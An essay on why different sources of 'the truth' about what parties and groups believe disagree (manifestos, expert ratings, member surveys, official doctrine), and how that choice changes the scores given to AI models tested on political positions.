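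A broken pledge doesn't show that the party was insincere. Parties governing alone kept more of their pledges than parties in coalitions, and within a coalition the prime minister's party did better than its partners. A junior partner may have meant all its promises but lacked the votes to keep them. A later study, *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?*, found that parties in Quebec kept a smaller share of their pledges than Canada's federal parties did, partly because Quebec's government shares powers and money with the federal government.

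Parties also make promises they know they may be unable to keep, either to leave room for bargaining or to show commitment to their supporters. Thomson and colleagues give the example of American Republican platforms, which regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, although passing one would have required unrealistically large majorities in Congress. An AI that said the party favoured the amendment would still have been right about its position.

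Studies of pledges can't detect what parties leave out. A party could keep every promise in its manifesto, abolish the regional councils without warning, and still have a perfect record. The findings of Thomson and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Benoit and colleagues. The pledge findings give an AI good reason to take specific promises seriously, but no reason to assume that a party has no plans on subjects its manifesto omits.

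### Asking parties about what they left out

A voting advice application's questionnaire can cover a subject that a party's manifesto omits. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues compared parties' answers with their manifestos, but only on broad dimensions, where differences on individual statements can cancel out. Two smaller studies of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat made more detailed comparisons.

Israel's conference paper *Parties' Pledges in Voting Advice Applications and Election Programs* compared five parties' voting advice application answers from 2009 with their programmes. Each answer scored 0 if it fully agreed with the programme, 1 for a slight difference and 2 for a strong one. Israel found differences and interpreted them as attempts to appeal to different groups of voters.

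Flack's bachelor's thesis, *Party positions in voting advice applications and election manifestos* (2020), compared six parties' answers from 2017 with their programmes. Every party departed from its programme somewhere. The answers took stronger positions than the programmes, partly because some statements concerned matters that the programmes hadn't covered. Flack had expected the answers to look more moderate.

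If parties left subjects out of their manifestos to hide their views, they would probably have been evasive about those subjects in the Wahl-O-Mat. Flack's result suggests that some omissions have more ordinary causes, such as lack of space. But the format may make answers look firmer than they are, because a party that supports a proposal with reservations can only choose "agree" or "neutral". Parties also know that voters will see their answers before the election, so even a perfect match between a party's answers and its manifesto may show only that its public statements are consistent, not that it intends to act on them.

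### Telling concealment from expert error

A party's actions when it governs alone can help show whether the experts or the manifesto described its intentions correctly. Researchers could look for parties that experts had rated as centralist but whose manifestos favoured decentralisation. If such a party took powers away from the regions once in office, the experts probably knew something the manifesto left out. If it gave the regions more power as promised, its reputation had probably misled the experts. The ratings would have to predate the election so that hindsight couldn't affect them. Researchers would also need many such cases, because a financial crisis or a court ruling can change a government's plans.

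Party archives could provide more direct evidence. If a draft manifesto proposed abolishing regional councils and the published version didn't, the minutes might show whether the leaders had dropped the idea or only decided not to mention it. Archives often open decades later, so they would be more useful for checking old answer keys than for testing an AI on today's parties.

An experiment could test whether experts rely on a party's reputation. Some would rate the party from a file of its bills, votes and speeches with its name removed, and others would rate the same file with the name included. If only the named version received a centralist rating, the name would have influenced the experts. Experts on the party's own country might recognise it even without the name, so the experiment would work better with experts on other countries.

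Researchers could also anonymously survey a party's candidates, asking them the same question that experts answer about where the party's leadership stands on decentralisation. If the candidates said their leaders opposed it despite a manifesto in favour of it, that would be strong evidence of concealment. If their answers matched the manifesto, expert error would be the more likely explanation.

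## Whether the group is its leaders, its members or its procedures

Sources can disagree about a party's views and all be correct, because each measures a different thing that people call "the party". Explanations based on concealment or expert error instead assume that the party has one position and that one of the sources gets it wrong. Tim Bale, in *Labour members want Corbyn to back second EU referendum*, reports a survey of 1,034 members of Britain's Labour Party and 1,675 voters. About 83% of the members had voted to remain in the European Union, while their leader, Jeremy Corbyn, seemed willing to see Britain leave. His stance also differed from the views of most Labour voters.

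An AI's answer to whether Labour accepted Brexit could get opposite marks depending on whether it was graded against Corbyn's speeches or the members' survey, even if neither contained an error. Corbyn had repeatedly said that Labour's policy should reflect its members' wishes, so by his own standard the survey was the better answer key.

### What it takes for a group to believe something

Philosophers disagree about what makes a sentence such as "the party believes nuclear power is unsafe" true. The simplest account is that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes this view to Anthony Quinton and calls it summative, because it adds up individual beliefs. On this view, the answer key should come from a survey of members.

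Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, argues that everyday talk about groups fits a different account, on which a group believes what its members have jointly accepted. Members jointly accept a view when they openly agree to let it stand as the group's, even if they don't hold it themselves. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press, 2014), describes a philosophy department choosing the last graduate student to admit. Everyone agrees to treat Jane Smith as the most qualified candidate, although each of them privately thinks only that the administration is most likely to approve her. The department then defends the choice to administrators and tries hard to recruit her. On Gilbert's account the department believes she is the best candidate, but a survey of its members would find that none of them believes it.

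When a party conference approves a manifesto, at least the delegates seem to have jointly accepted it. It is less clear whether the other members have also accepted it just by paying their subscriptions.

Lackey thinks joint acceptance fails as an account of group belief because it counts some of a group's lies as beliefs. In a lightly fictionalised example, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and harmful, but agree for financial reasons that the company's official position will be the opposite. They have jointly accepted this position and defend it in public, so on Gilbert's account the company believes it, but most people would call it a lie.

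This objection matters a great deal if someone asks what a group believes, but much less if they ask for its official position. The company's official position is that smoking is fairly harmless, whatever its directors think. An AI would be correct to report this as the company's stated position, but probably wrong to report it as the company's belief.

Mohammad Shokri, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, offers an account between Quinton's and Gilbert's, in which a group believes something if enough of its members think it follows from considerations that belong to the group, and think most other members agree. For example, a Green who personally supports nuclear power might still think that a party with Green principles should oppose it. A survey could measure this by asking respondents what the party should support, given what it stands for, as well as what they themselves want.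 The two questions could easily produce different majorities.

### When majorities contradict each other

Parties also have procedures, such as conference votes, for turning their members' opinions into a position. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that the choice of procedure can decide the position, even when no member changes their opinion. Its main example is a court of three judges, but the same thing can happen with three party members. Suppose all three agree that the party should back new nuclear reactors if, and only if, nuclear power is both safe and affordable.

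| Member | Safe? | Affordable? | Back new reactors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members think nuclear power is safe, and most think it is affordable. All agree that the party should back the reactors if both are true, yet most oppose them. Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views are not, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The party rejects the reactors if it votes on them directly, but backs them if it votes on safety and cost and lets those results settle the matter.

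List and Pettit also describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. A majority accepts each of the three premises in favour, yet all three workers oppose the sacrifice, so voting on the premises would commit the group to something none of them wants.

A survey of members therefore may not give an AI a consistent set of answers to copy. If the majority answers in the table are the answer key, an AI that follows the members' own rule can get at most two of the three questions right. Marking the AI against the share of members who hold each view avoids this problem, because 67% for safety, 67% for affordability and 33% for the reactors don't contradict each other.

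A tester can check from survey results whether most members could hold each of two views without most holding both. If 60% of members think nuclear power is safe and 60% think it is affordable, the share who think both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If more than 75% hold each view, more than half must hold both.

List and Pettit prove that the difficulty isn't limited to simple majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any consistent opinions from members, counts all members equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question. Real parties give up at least one of these conditions, for instance by having a small committee draft the programme or by letting earlier decisions limit later ones. List and Pettit imagine a party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend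 more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If most members oppose those cuts and the party won't borrow, it must either overrule them or drop an earlier promise. Its programme may then differ from a members' survey because only the programme has to be consistent.

### Whether activists are more extreme

The best-known claim about how opinion differs within parties is John May's 1973 "law of curvilinear disparity". Marino, Seddone and Valbruzzi (2026), in *Analyzing ideological disparities in multi-speed membership parties*, explain that May divided a party into top leaders (such as ministers and members of parliament), sub-leaders (such as activists and conference delegates) and non-leaders (such as ordinary voters). May expected the sub-leaders to be the most radical, the voters the most moderate, and the leaders in between. If that were generally true,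 a tester could predict how an answer key based on activists would differ from one based on leaders.

Most tests have not supported May's law. Marino and colleagues review several, including Pippa Norris's study of the 1992 British election, in which local party officers' views fell between those of voters and leaders. Bäckersten found the pattern in Sweden only in the more extreme parties. Van Holsteyn et al. (2017), in *From May's Laws to May's legacy*, compared Dutch voters, party members and members of parliament, and concluded that researchers should dismiss the law.

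The British evidence is also mostly against May's law. For *The Death of May's Law*, Wager, Bale and colleagues (2022) surveyed members of parliament (MPs), party members and voters. Conservative MPs were well to the right of their voters on economic issues, and Labour MPs were more socially liberal than theirs. The gaps between MPs and party members were much smaller. In Bale's *Should No10 prepare for a war on woke?*, 17% of Labour members and 9% of Labour MPs agree with a statement about young people and traditional British values. On that question, the MPs were further than the members from Labour's more traditional voters, whereas May's law predicts that they would be closer.

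Springer argues in *Fixing May's Law?* that these studies were wrong to test the law on leaders' personal opinions. May expected leaders to be moderate because they need votes, which explains why they would adopt moderate policies but not why they would privately hold moderate views. Using surveys of German party members from 1998, 2009 and 2017, Springer replaced the leaders' personal opinions with the party's positions. May's pattern then became one of the most common, though still far from a law. This fits the finding by Ecker and colleagues that manifestos make parties look more centrist than their politicians' own answers do. "The leaders' view" can therefore mean either what they think or the line they have adopted, and the two may lie on opposite sides of the activists' views.

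Recent figures for the lower layers come from Italy's Democratic Party. Marino and colleagues compared its members and voters with its sympathisers, who vote in its open leadership contests without joining. The table gives each group's average self-placement on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right).

| Leadership contest | Members | Sympathisers | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2.83 | 2.90 | 3.68 |
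| 2013 | 2.82 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
| 2017 | 2.92 | 3.26 | 3.49 |
| 2019 | 2.80 | 2.94 | 3.61 |
| 2023 | 2.67 | 2.57 | 3.40 |

Members were always to the left of voters, by between 0.36 and 0.85 points. Since the standard deviation within each group was about 1.5, even the largest gap leaves much overlap. An AI that placed "the party" at 3 would be within 0.7 points of every average in the table. Part of the gap may come from the method. The researchers interviewed members and sympathisers as they voted in the leadership contests, so members who didn't vote are missing, while the voters' answers come from separate election surveys. The data include no leaders, so they can't be used to test May's full claim.

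In the 2023 contest, the procedure decided who would speak for the party. Stefano Bonaccini won the members-only first round, but Elly Schlein won the open vote that followed, helped by sympathisers who were unusually left-wing that year.

British figures suggest that Labour members may be closer to voters in their views than people assume. In *Labour members are not as unrepresentative of voters as widely assumed*, Seyd and Whiteley (2026) used a 2024 survey of 30,445 people, including 471 Labour members. They combined the answers to five statements into a left-right scale, on which lower scores are further left. Members averaged 8.5 and all voters 10.5. On a second scale, from liberal to authoritarian, members averaged 13 and voters 16.7. If the scores are simple sums, the average gap per statement is 0.4 points on the first scale and about 0.7 on the second, with five answer options for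 each statement.

Seyd and Whiteley conclude that Labour members are not very unrepresentative of "their voters", but they compared members with the whole electorate. The gap between members and Labour's own voters is probably smaller than the one they measured.

### Where parties and their voters part ways

Parties and their voters can be close on a broad scale but still differ widely on particular issues. According to Gatti, a 2023 review by Elsässer and Schäfer found that parties differ considerably from their own voters on issues that have little to do with left and right, such as immigration, European integration, gender and the environment.

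A likely reason is that voters have to choose a whole package of policies. Someone who votes Labour for its economic policy gets its immigration policy too, whether or not they like it. Economic policy can also divide a party from its voters. Research Live (2020) reports that almost three-quarters of British voters thought there was one law for the rich and one for the poor, compared with 5% of Conservative MPs. The voter figure includes people who vote for other parties, so the gap between Conservative MPs and their own voters was probably smaller.

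The size of these gaps is uncertain, because Gatti's three sets of estimates agreed fairly well on Europe but often poorly on the other issues. Still, an AI that infers voters' views from their party's programme is more likely to be wrong about immigration than about where they stand on the left-right scale.

### Catholics and the Catholic Church

The Catholic Church is an especially clear case of the difference between a group's members and its authorities, because it has a published doctrine and millions of members who can be surveyed. Pope Paul VI restated the church's ban on artificial contraception in the 1968 encyclical *Humanae Vitae*. In February 2025, Pew Research Center asked 1,787 American Catholics what the church should do about contraception and other matters. The table shows the share in favour of each change, from *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be 'More Inclusive'*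 (2025).

| The church should | All US Catholics | Those at Mass weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Allow birth control | 84% | 72% |
| Allow in vitro fertilisation | 83% | 71% |
| Allow women to become deacons | 68% | 54% |
| Allow priests to marry | 63% | 49% |
| Allow women to become priests | 59% | 41% |

If someone asks "What does the Catholic Church teach about contraception?", an AI should answer from doctrine. The church objects to methods that prevent sex from leading to conception, including condoms, the pill and sterilisation. It allows married couples to space births by abstaining on fertile days. The 84% figure doesn't affect whether this answer is correct, because lay Catholics don't decide doctrine.

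If the question is "What do Catholics think about contraception?", the AI should answer from surveys. A good reply would be that most American Catholics, including most who attend Mass weekly, want the church to allow birth control, although the church teaches that artificial methods are wrong. An AI that gave only the doctrine would describe a view that most of these Catholics want the church to change.

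The reply should also keep to the survey question. Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether the church should "allow Catholics to use birth control". Someone who considers contraception a sin could still want the church to leave the decision to couples, so the survey is weaker evidence about how many Catholics consider contraception morally acceptable.

American Catholics don't represent all Catholics either. The Washington Times (2024) reports that majorities of Catholics in six Latin American countries also wanted the church to permit birth control, including 86% in Argentina. Those results are not evidence of what Catholics in Africa or Asia think.

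Who counts as a Catholic matters more for some questions than for others. The survey included everyone who identified as Catholic, and 39% of them attended services seldom or never. Counting only weekly attenders lowers support for birth control by 12 points, but a large majority still supports it. The same change reduces support for women priests from a majority to a minority. Before marking an AI on "Catholics support women priests", a tester therefore has to decide whether to count people who never go to Mass.

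### Groups that nobody is entitled to speak for

Many communities have no recognised authority like the Catholic Church's, so people can dispute who speaks for them.

The political theorist Michael Saward argued in 2006 that representation is a claim that others may accept or reject, and that elections are only one basis for it. He breaks a claim into five parts. A maker presents a subject (the would-be representative) to an audience as standing for an object (the maker's portrayal of the group). The fifth part is the referent, the actual people being portrayed.

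Suppose an association of people who use sign language tells a government that deaf people see deafness as a culture and not a disability. The association is both the maker and the subject of this claim, and the government is the audience. The object is deaf people as the association portrays them, a community with its own language. But the referent is all deaf people, including those who lost their hearing at 75 and never learned to sign, and many of them may well see deafness as a disability. If a tester uses the association's statement as the answer key for "deaf people", the key will match the association's portrayal but may be wrong about deaf people as a whole.

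Saward thinks an unelected group can represent people well if those people have a real chance to reject it and don't. The tester could look for evidence of this, such as how many deaf people belong to the association and whether rival organisations dispute what it tells the government. Without such evidence, the safest correct answer attributes the view to the association by name.

A survey reduces the dependence on spokespeople, but someone still has to decide who counts as a member. A survey of deaf people, for example, could cover everyone with severe hearing loss or only those who identify with a deaf community. Publishing the results under both definitions would at least show whether the choice affects the answer.

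### Naming the layer in the question

Many of these conflicts disappear if the tester says whose view the question is about. "What does Labour think about nuclear power?" could become "What did Labour's manifesto promise?", "How did most Labour MPs vote?" or "What share of Labour members want new reactors?" Each version has an obvious source, and the answers can differ without contradicting each other. Chapel Hill's questions on Europe already do this by naming the party leadership. Rewriting a question takes little effort, so AI testers have little excuse for asking only about "the party".

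Chatbot users will still ask vague questions, however. A reasonable default is to treat an organisation's name as a request for its official position and a plural such as "Catholics" as a request for its members' views. The default fails for a name like "the Greens", which can mean a party or the people who vote for it. For such names, a tester can accept an accurate answer about either, provided the AI makes clear which one it is describing. If the two differ sharply, the best answer mentions both.

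A question can specify whether it means a group's leaders, members or procedures and still have no known answer. For example, there may be no survey of a small party's members. An AI asked what those members think should then get full marks for replying that there is no good evidence.

It also can't settle what a party will do next, because that depends on which layer prevails. At the time of Bale's survey, Corbyn's public stance was the correct answer to where Labour's leader stood on Brexit. But Labour went into the December 2019 election promising a second referendum, so the members' views were the better guide to its next manifesto.

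## How much an AI's score depends on the answer key

Scoring the same AI answers against several sources shows how much the score depends on the source. Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping (A)Ideology* with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. For each European Parliament election from 1979 to 2019, they formed every possible pair of the European parties that experts, manifesto coders or voters had placed on a left-right scale around that time. They asked the model which party in each pair was more right-wing in that year, identifying the parties only by name and country. For 2009, the 229 parties with Chapel Hill ratings made 26,106 pairs. The researchers asked each question seven times and kept the most common answer.

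A Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that resembles chess ratings, turned these answers into a left-right score for each party. It assumes that the chance of one party being the model's choice depends only on the gap between the two parties' scores, a and b:

chance of choosing the first party = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two parties with equal scores would each be chosen half the time, and a party with a one-point lead would be chosen 73% of the time.

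For 2009, GPT-3.5's scores correlated at 0.78 with the experts' ratings, 0.58 with voters' placements and 0.44 with the manifestos' Rile scores. A tester with only one of these answer keys might have called the model good, mediocre or poor, depending on which one.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and its training data ended in September 2021. In the *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models, though these are also several generations behind today's. The table shows the correlations for 2009.

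| Model | Experts | Voters | Manifestos (Rile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the correlation rose by 0.14 with experts and 0.16 with voters, but by only 0.01 with manifestos. A tester using experts or voters as the answer key would therefore have reported much more progress than one using manifestos. In 2009, the experts' ratings correlated at just 0.44 with the manifesto scores, so a model could hardly improve on a correlation of 0.45 with the manifestos by becoming more like the experts. But 2009 was a bad year for the manifesto key. In 2019, experts and manifestos correlated at 0.73.

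The three keys also cover different parties, which could have affected the comparison. To rule this out, Di Leo and colleagues took 873 cases in which a party had both an expert rating and a manifesto score, and used the two together to predict GPT-3.5's score. The expert rating had about seven times as much weight as the manifesto score.

### Same manifestos, different marks

The low marks against manifestos come partly from how researchers convert manifestos into numbers. Di Leo and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's 2009 scores with four left-right scales, all built from the same coded manifestos. The correlation was 0.45 with Rile, 0.44 with the logit scale, and almost exactly zero with a scale that reduces all the categories to a single factor. It was 0.69 with a scale by Simon Franzmann and André Kaiser, which allows for issues on which nearly all parties want the same thing. This is much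 closer to the 0.78 correlation with expert scores. Switching from Rile to the Franzmann-Kaiser scale raised GPT-3.5's correlation by more than switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o raised the correlation with expert scores.

Leaving out two Greek parties, the communists and the Coalition of the Radical Left, raised the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and Rile for southern European parties from −0.11 to 0.55. Rile put the communists at 70.59 on a scale where 100 is the far right, so GPT-3.5 lowered its correlation by correctly placing them on the left. Di Leo and colleagues suspect typing errors. Another possible cause is that speeches were used in place of missing Greek manifestos, a problem Gemenis found in earlier data, where it had made the communists look right-wing.

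In their study of language models reading 235 manifestos, Benoit and colleagues found that the models' scores on taxes and public spending correlated at 0.87 with expert ratings but at less than 0.6 with positions calculated from the Manifesto Project's coding of the same documents. This also suggests that the coded data are a bigger problem than the manifestos. An AI that understood the manifestos perfectly could still have scored badly when compared with the coded positions.

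Researchers who use a single key can easily mistake its errors for the AI's. Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, tested five older models on manifestos from Germany, Britain and the United States. They report that the models rated left-wing and right-wing manifestos as 73.64% less extreme than the Manifesto Project's coders did. They treat the coders' scores as the true positions, assuming the coders were probably accurate, but the coders' low agreement in reliability tests makes this a weak assumption. Coding errors tend to pull scores towards the centre, though, so they probably don't explain why the models' scores were even more centrist.

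*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, October 2026) replicates the pairwise comparisons with current models: GPT-6 Luna, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, and JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. JEV did better than Qwen and better than GPT-3.5 had done. It also did slightly better than GPT-6 Luna, but the difference was within the margin of error.

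GPT-6 Luna's probabilities are a poor guide to which pairs of parties are too close to call. It gave a probability below 1% or above 99% on 74% of party comparisons, compared with 16% for Qwen. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that JEV's probabilities matched its accuracy better than GPT-6 Luna's did, and Qwen's were about as good as JEV's. To find the pairs on which the answer key is doubtful, a tester still has to look at how far the experts disagree.

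### Whether the AI and the experts share the same impressions

An AI can agree with experts because it has learned where parties stand, or because it has absorbed the parties' reputations from the newspapers and journals the experts read or from articles they wrote. In the second case, the test is partly circular. Di Leo and colleagues think that GPT-3.5's scores reflect reputation more than policy, and that the model and the experts may have similar biases.

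In the simplest form of circularity, the model would have memorised the answer key. Di Leo and colleagues looked for the key's data files in ten years of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Most of the files they could open were codebooks and other documentation, which makes direct copying less likely. But OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, and the search covered only data files, so it would have missed a journal article or encyclopedia entry that gave a party's rating.

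They also tested GPT-3.5 on elections held after its training data ended. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with the manifesto scores for those elections, similar to earlier years. The model can't have memorised those manifesto scores, because the manifestos hadn't been written by then. But it could have relied on the reputations of parties that already existed, and this test used only the manifesto key.

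The evidence against memorised ratings is better when models read manifestos instead of answering from memory. Benoit and colleagues point out that models recalling expert scores should have matched the experts on every issue, but the correlation on decentralisation was only 0.49. They also asked three chatbots whether they would draw on Chapel Hill scores. Gemini said it would not, while ChatGPT said it could not guarantee that it wouldn't. These replies are poor evidence because chatbots can't reliably report how they arrive at their answers.

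Decentralisation could also be a useful test for models that answer from memory, because parties' manifestos barely differ on it but expert ratings of the parties do. If a model given only party names closely matched the experts, its answers would have to come from something other than the manifestos. That could be the parties' reputations or knowledge of what they do. Parties that had recently changed course could help separate these two explanations, if the sources agreed better on which parties those were.

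### The reliability ceiling

Errors in an answer key limit the score that even a perfect AI can get. If a tester copied 10 of 100 official answers wrongly, an AI that knew every party's real answer would score 90%. The limit is harder to calculate for expert ratings, because nobody knows which ones are wrong.

Benoit and colleagues used the experts' disagreements to estimate how well an AI could match the experts at best. They randomly divided each country's experts in the Benoit–Laver survey into two halves, averaged the ratings in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages, repeating this 1,000 times. The halves typically correlated at about 0.90, and Benoit and colleagues treat this as the upper bound for an AI.

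The correlation between two halves of an expert panel is too low to be an upper bound on an AI's correlation with the experts. The researchers' AI slightly exceeded the supposed bounds, with correlations of 0.92 on social issues and 0.89 on immigration against bounds of 0.91 and 0.88. Both half-panels contain error, while a perfect AI's answers would contain none. The researchers also compared their AI with whole panels, which contain less error than halves do.

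Suppose real differences between parties contribute 90 to the variance of a half-panel's ratings, and error contributes 10. Two half-panels then correlate at 90/100 = 0.90. The full panel has twice as many experts, which halves the error variance to 5, so its reliability is 90/95, or about 0.95. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer directly from the correlation between the halves, r:

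reliability of the full panel = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.8 / 1.9 ≈ 0.95.

An error-free answer would have a correlation with the full panel equal to the square root of that reliability, about 0.97. The table shows the result of this calculation for each issue.

| Issue | Between half-panels | Ceiling for an error-free answer | AI's correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
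| Social issues | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Taxes and spending | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Immigration | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Environment | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Decentralisation | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The AI therefore had more room for improvement than Benoit and colleagues suggest. On taxes and spending, its score was just below the half-panel figure but 0.10 below the ceiling. The ceilings are approximate because most of the manifestos had ratings from Chapel Hill, whose panels are smaller. If individual experts are equally accurate in both surveys, using a panel of 12 experts instead of 16 lowers a ceiling of 0.97 by less than 0.01.

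Splitting a panel can't reveal errors that all the experts share, because both halves contain them. Suppose that 20 of the 90 points of variance that looked like real differences came from outdated reputations. An AI that knew the parties' true positions would correlate with the full panel at √(70/95), or 0.86, while one that had learned the same outdated reputations would correlate at √(90/95), or 0.97. The test would rank the mistaken AI well above the accurate one, and the experts' close agreement would make the result look trustworthy.

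### People's own repeat answers

Simulations of individual people have a similar ceiling, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them. On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, the simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported 85%. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues released a public dataset on about 2,000 Americans that allows similar comparisons, because its final round repeats some earlier questions.

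Dividing an AI's score by people's own consistency is fairer than using the raw score, but the result isn't a share of the best possible score. Suppose someone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time. Two of her answers will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. An AI that always gave her settled view would match her answers 90% of the time, so its adjusted score would be 90/82, or 110%. An AI that matched 69% of her answers would get an adjusted score of 84%, although 69% is only 77% of the best possible score of 90%.

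The equivalent for a party would be to split a survey of its members into random halves and check how closely the results agree. This would measure sampling error but miss any bias that affected both halves, such as moderate members declining to take part.

### How to score silence

When a source states no position, the party may have no policy or the source may lack information. Benoit and colleagues told their models to return "not applicable" if a text contained no clear position. All three models received the same manifestos, but they differed widely in how often their summaries led to a missing score.

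| Issue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 42% | 27% | 24% |
| Social issues | 24% | 38% | 21% |
| Decentralisation | 20% | 13% | 1% |
| Environment | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| All six issues | 21% | 16% | 9% |

Depending on which of these models a tester used to build an answer key, the key would be missing a fifth of the decentralisation positions or almost none. GPT-4o had fewer missing positions because it more readily inferred positions that weren't stated.

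Some scores are missing because the AI fails to find a position that is in the text. In an early trial by Benoit and colleagues, Claude's share of missing scores was 5% when it scored a summary of each manifesto and 46% when it scored the full document. Gemini's share rose from 24% to 50%. The manifestos were the same, so the AIs must have missed positions that were there in many of the extra cases.

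The way a tester scores unanswered questions can change which AI comes first. In the test on Japanese and South Korean manifestos, Attia and Chudziak told the models to say so if they weren't confident that they knew a party's platform. Claude Sonnet did this in 39 of its 72 replies and got 15 of the other 33 exactly right. Gemini 2.5 Flash never did, and got 14 of 55 right. If unanswered questions count as errors, Gemini leads 25% to 21%. If the tester leaves them out, Claude leads 45% to 25%. Claude may have answered only the easier questions, but it was also following the instructions. Only 2 of its 72 replies were wrong by two or more levels, compared with 24 of Gemini's 55.

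Some researchers prefer a guess to no answer. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), on measuring political positions in regions with little data, tells models to give their best estimate for unfamiliar political actors and mark it as low-confidence. That makes sense if the researchers then give uncertain estimates less weight. The instruction would be bad for a voter information service, where a user may see the estimate without the warning.

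### Gemini as a voting adviser

Atkinson and Saproza's *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (November 2026) shows how an apparent political tilt can depend on the answer key. The study used a survey of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Respondents gave their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy on scales from 1 to 11, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for.

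Researchers compared Gemini's advice with the recommendations of a simple formula. For each issue, the formula multiplies the distance between the voter's and the party's positions by the importance the voter gives the issue. It then adds up the results and recommends the party with the lowest total. The formula took party positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill survey. Gemini was given no party positions, so it had to rely on its own knowledge.

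Gemini and the formula chose the same party for just under 70% of respondents. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with about 19% for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the formula had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the Left party (Die Linke) to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula, and most of the difference went to the SPD. Like the chatbots in the Dutch test, Gemini usually got the voter's side of politics right but favoured a better-known party on that side.

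The tilt in Gemini's recommendations isn't due to chance. When Atkinson and Saproza ran the test again, Gemini gave 85% of respondents the same recommendation as before, and each party's share of all recommendations hardly changed.

The answer key might explain some of the tilt. Gemini's 29% doesn't depend on Chapel Hill, but the formula's 19% does. If immigration were the only issue and experts put the CDU/CSU at 8 and the AfD at 11, the halfway point would be 9.5, so the formula would match voters who answered 10 or 11 with the AfD. If another source put the two parties at 7 and 10, the halfway point would be 8.5, and voters who answered 9 would be matched with the AfD too. The formula's AfD share would rise and the tilt would shrink, even though Gemini's advice had not changed. Parties often look more moderate in their manifestos than in expert ratings, so a key based on manifestos might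 well have this effect.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may give the issues different weights. They didn't test these explanations or try another answer key.

Two further runs could help explain the tilt. The researchers could ask Gemini to place the parties on the three scales and use those placements in the formula. If the AfD's share rose to about 29%, Gemini's placement of the parties would explain the tilt. They could also put the Chapel Hill positions in Gemini's prompt. If Gemini still recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents, the cause would more likely be how it matches voters with parties.

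The study's favorable result depends on the same answer key. Gemini's advice would have moved just over half of respondents to a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and about 12% to a party further away. The study measures closeness using the Chapel Hill experts' party positions, so the formula's choice is by definition the best possible. If the experts had misplaced a party and Gemini had placed it correctly, Gemini's better advice would have counted as a mistake.

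### What testers can do

Di Leo and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to judge parties by their "overall ideological stance", a phrase taken from the Chapel Hill survey. An answer based on a party's general reputation arguably fits that question. Researchers could repeat the comparisons but ask which party's manifesto was further right. If the model's answers moved closer to the manifesto scores, the wording was part of the problem. If they stayed the same, the model probably has only one general representation of each party, and a more precise question would make the marking fairer without improving the answers.

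Matching the answer key to the task would have prevented some of the odd results above. A tester who wants to know whether an AI can report a manifesto's content should mark its answers against the text, not a Rile score. But sometimes the best key doesn't exist. For Atkinson and Saproza's voters, it would arguably be the parties' own positions on the three survey questions, but the Wahl-O-Mat records their positions on specific proposals instead. Expert ratings were a reasonable substitute, as long as readers know that they are one.

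Testers should report scores against several answer keys. Expert ratings alone would not have shown that GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-3.5 disappears against Rile. They should choose the keys before they see the results, so they can't pick the most flattering one, and use the same parties for each. They should not average the scores, because the average can hide the differences between keys. GPT-4o's correlations of 0.92, 0.74 and 0.45 average 0.70, which doesn't describe its agreement with any of the sources. The three keys also aren't independent if experts and voters both rely on reputation.

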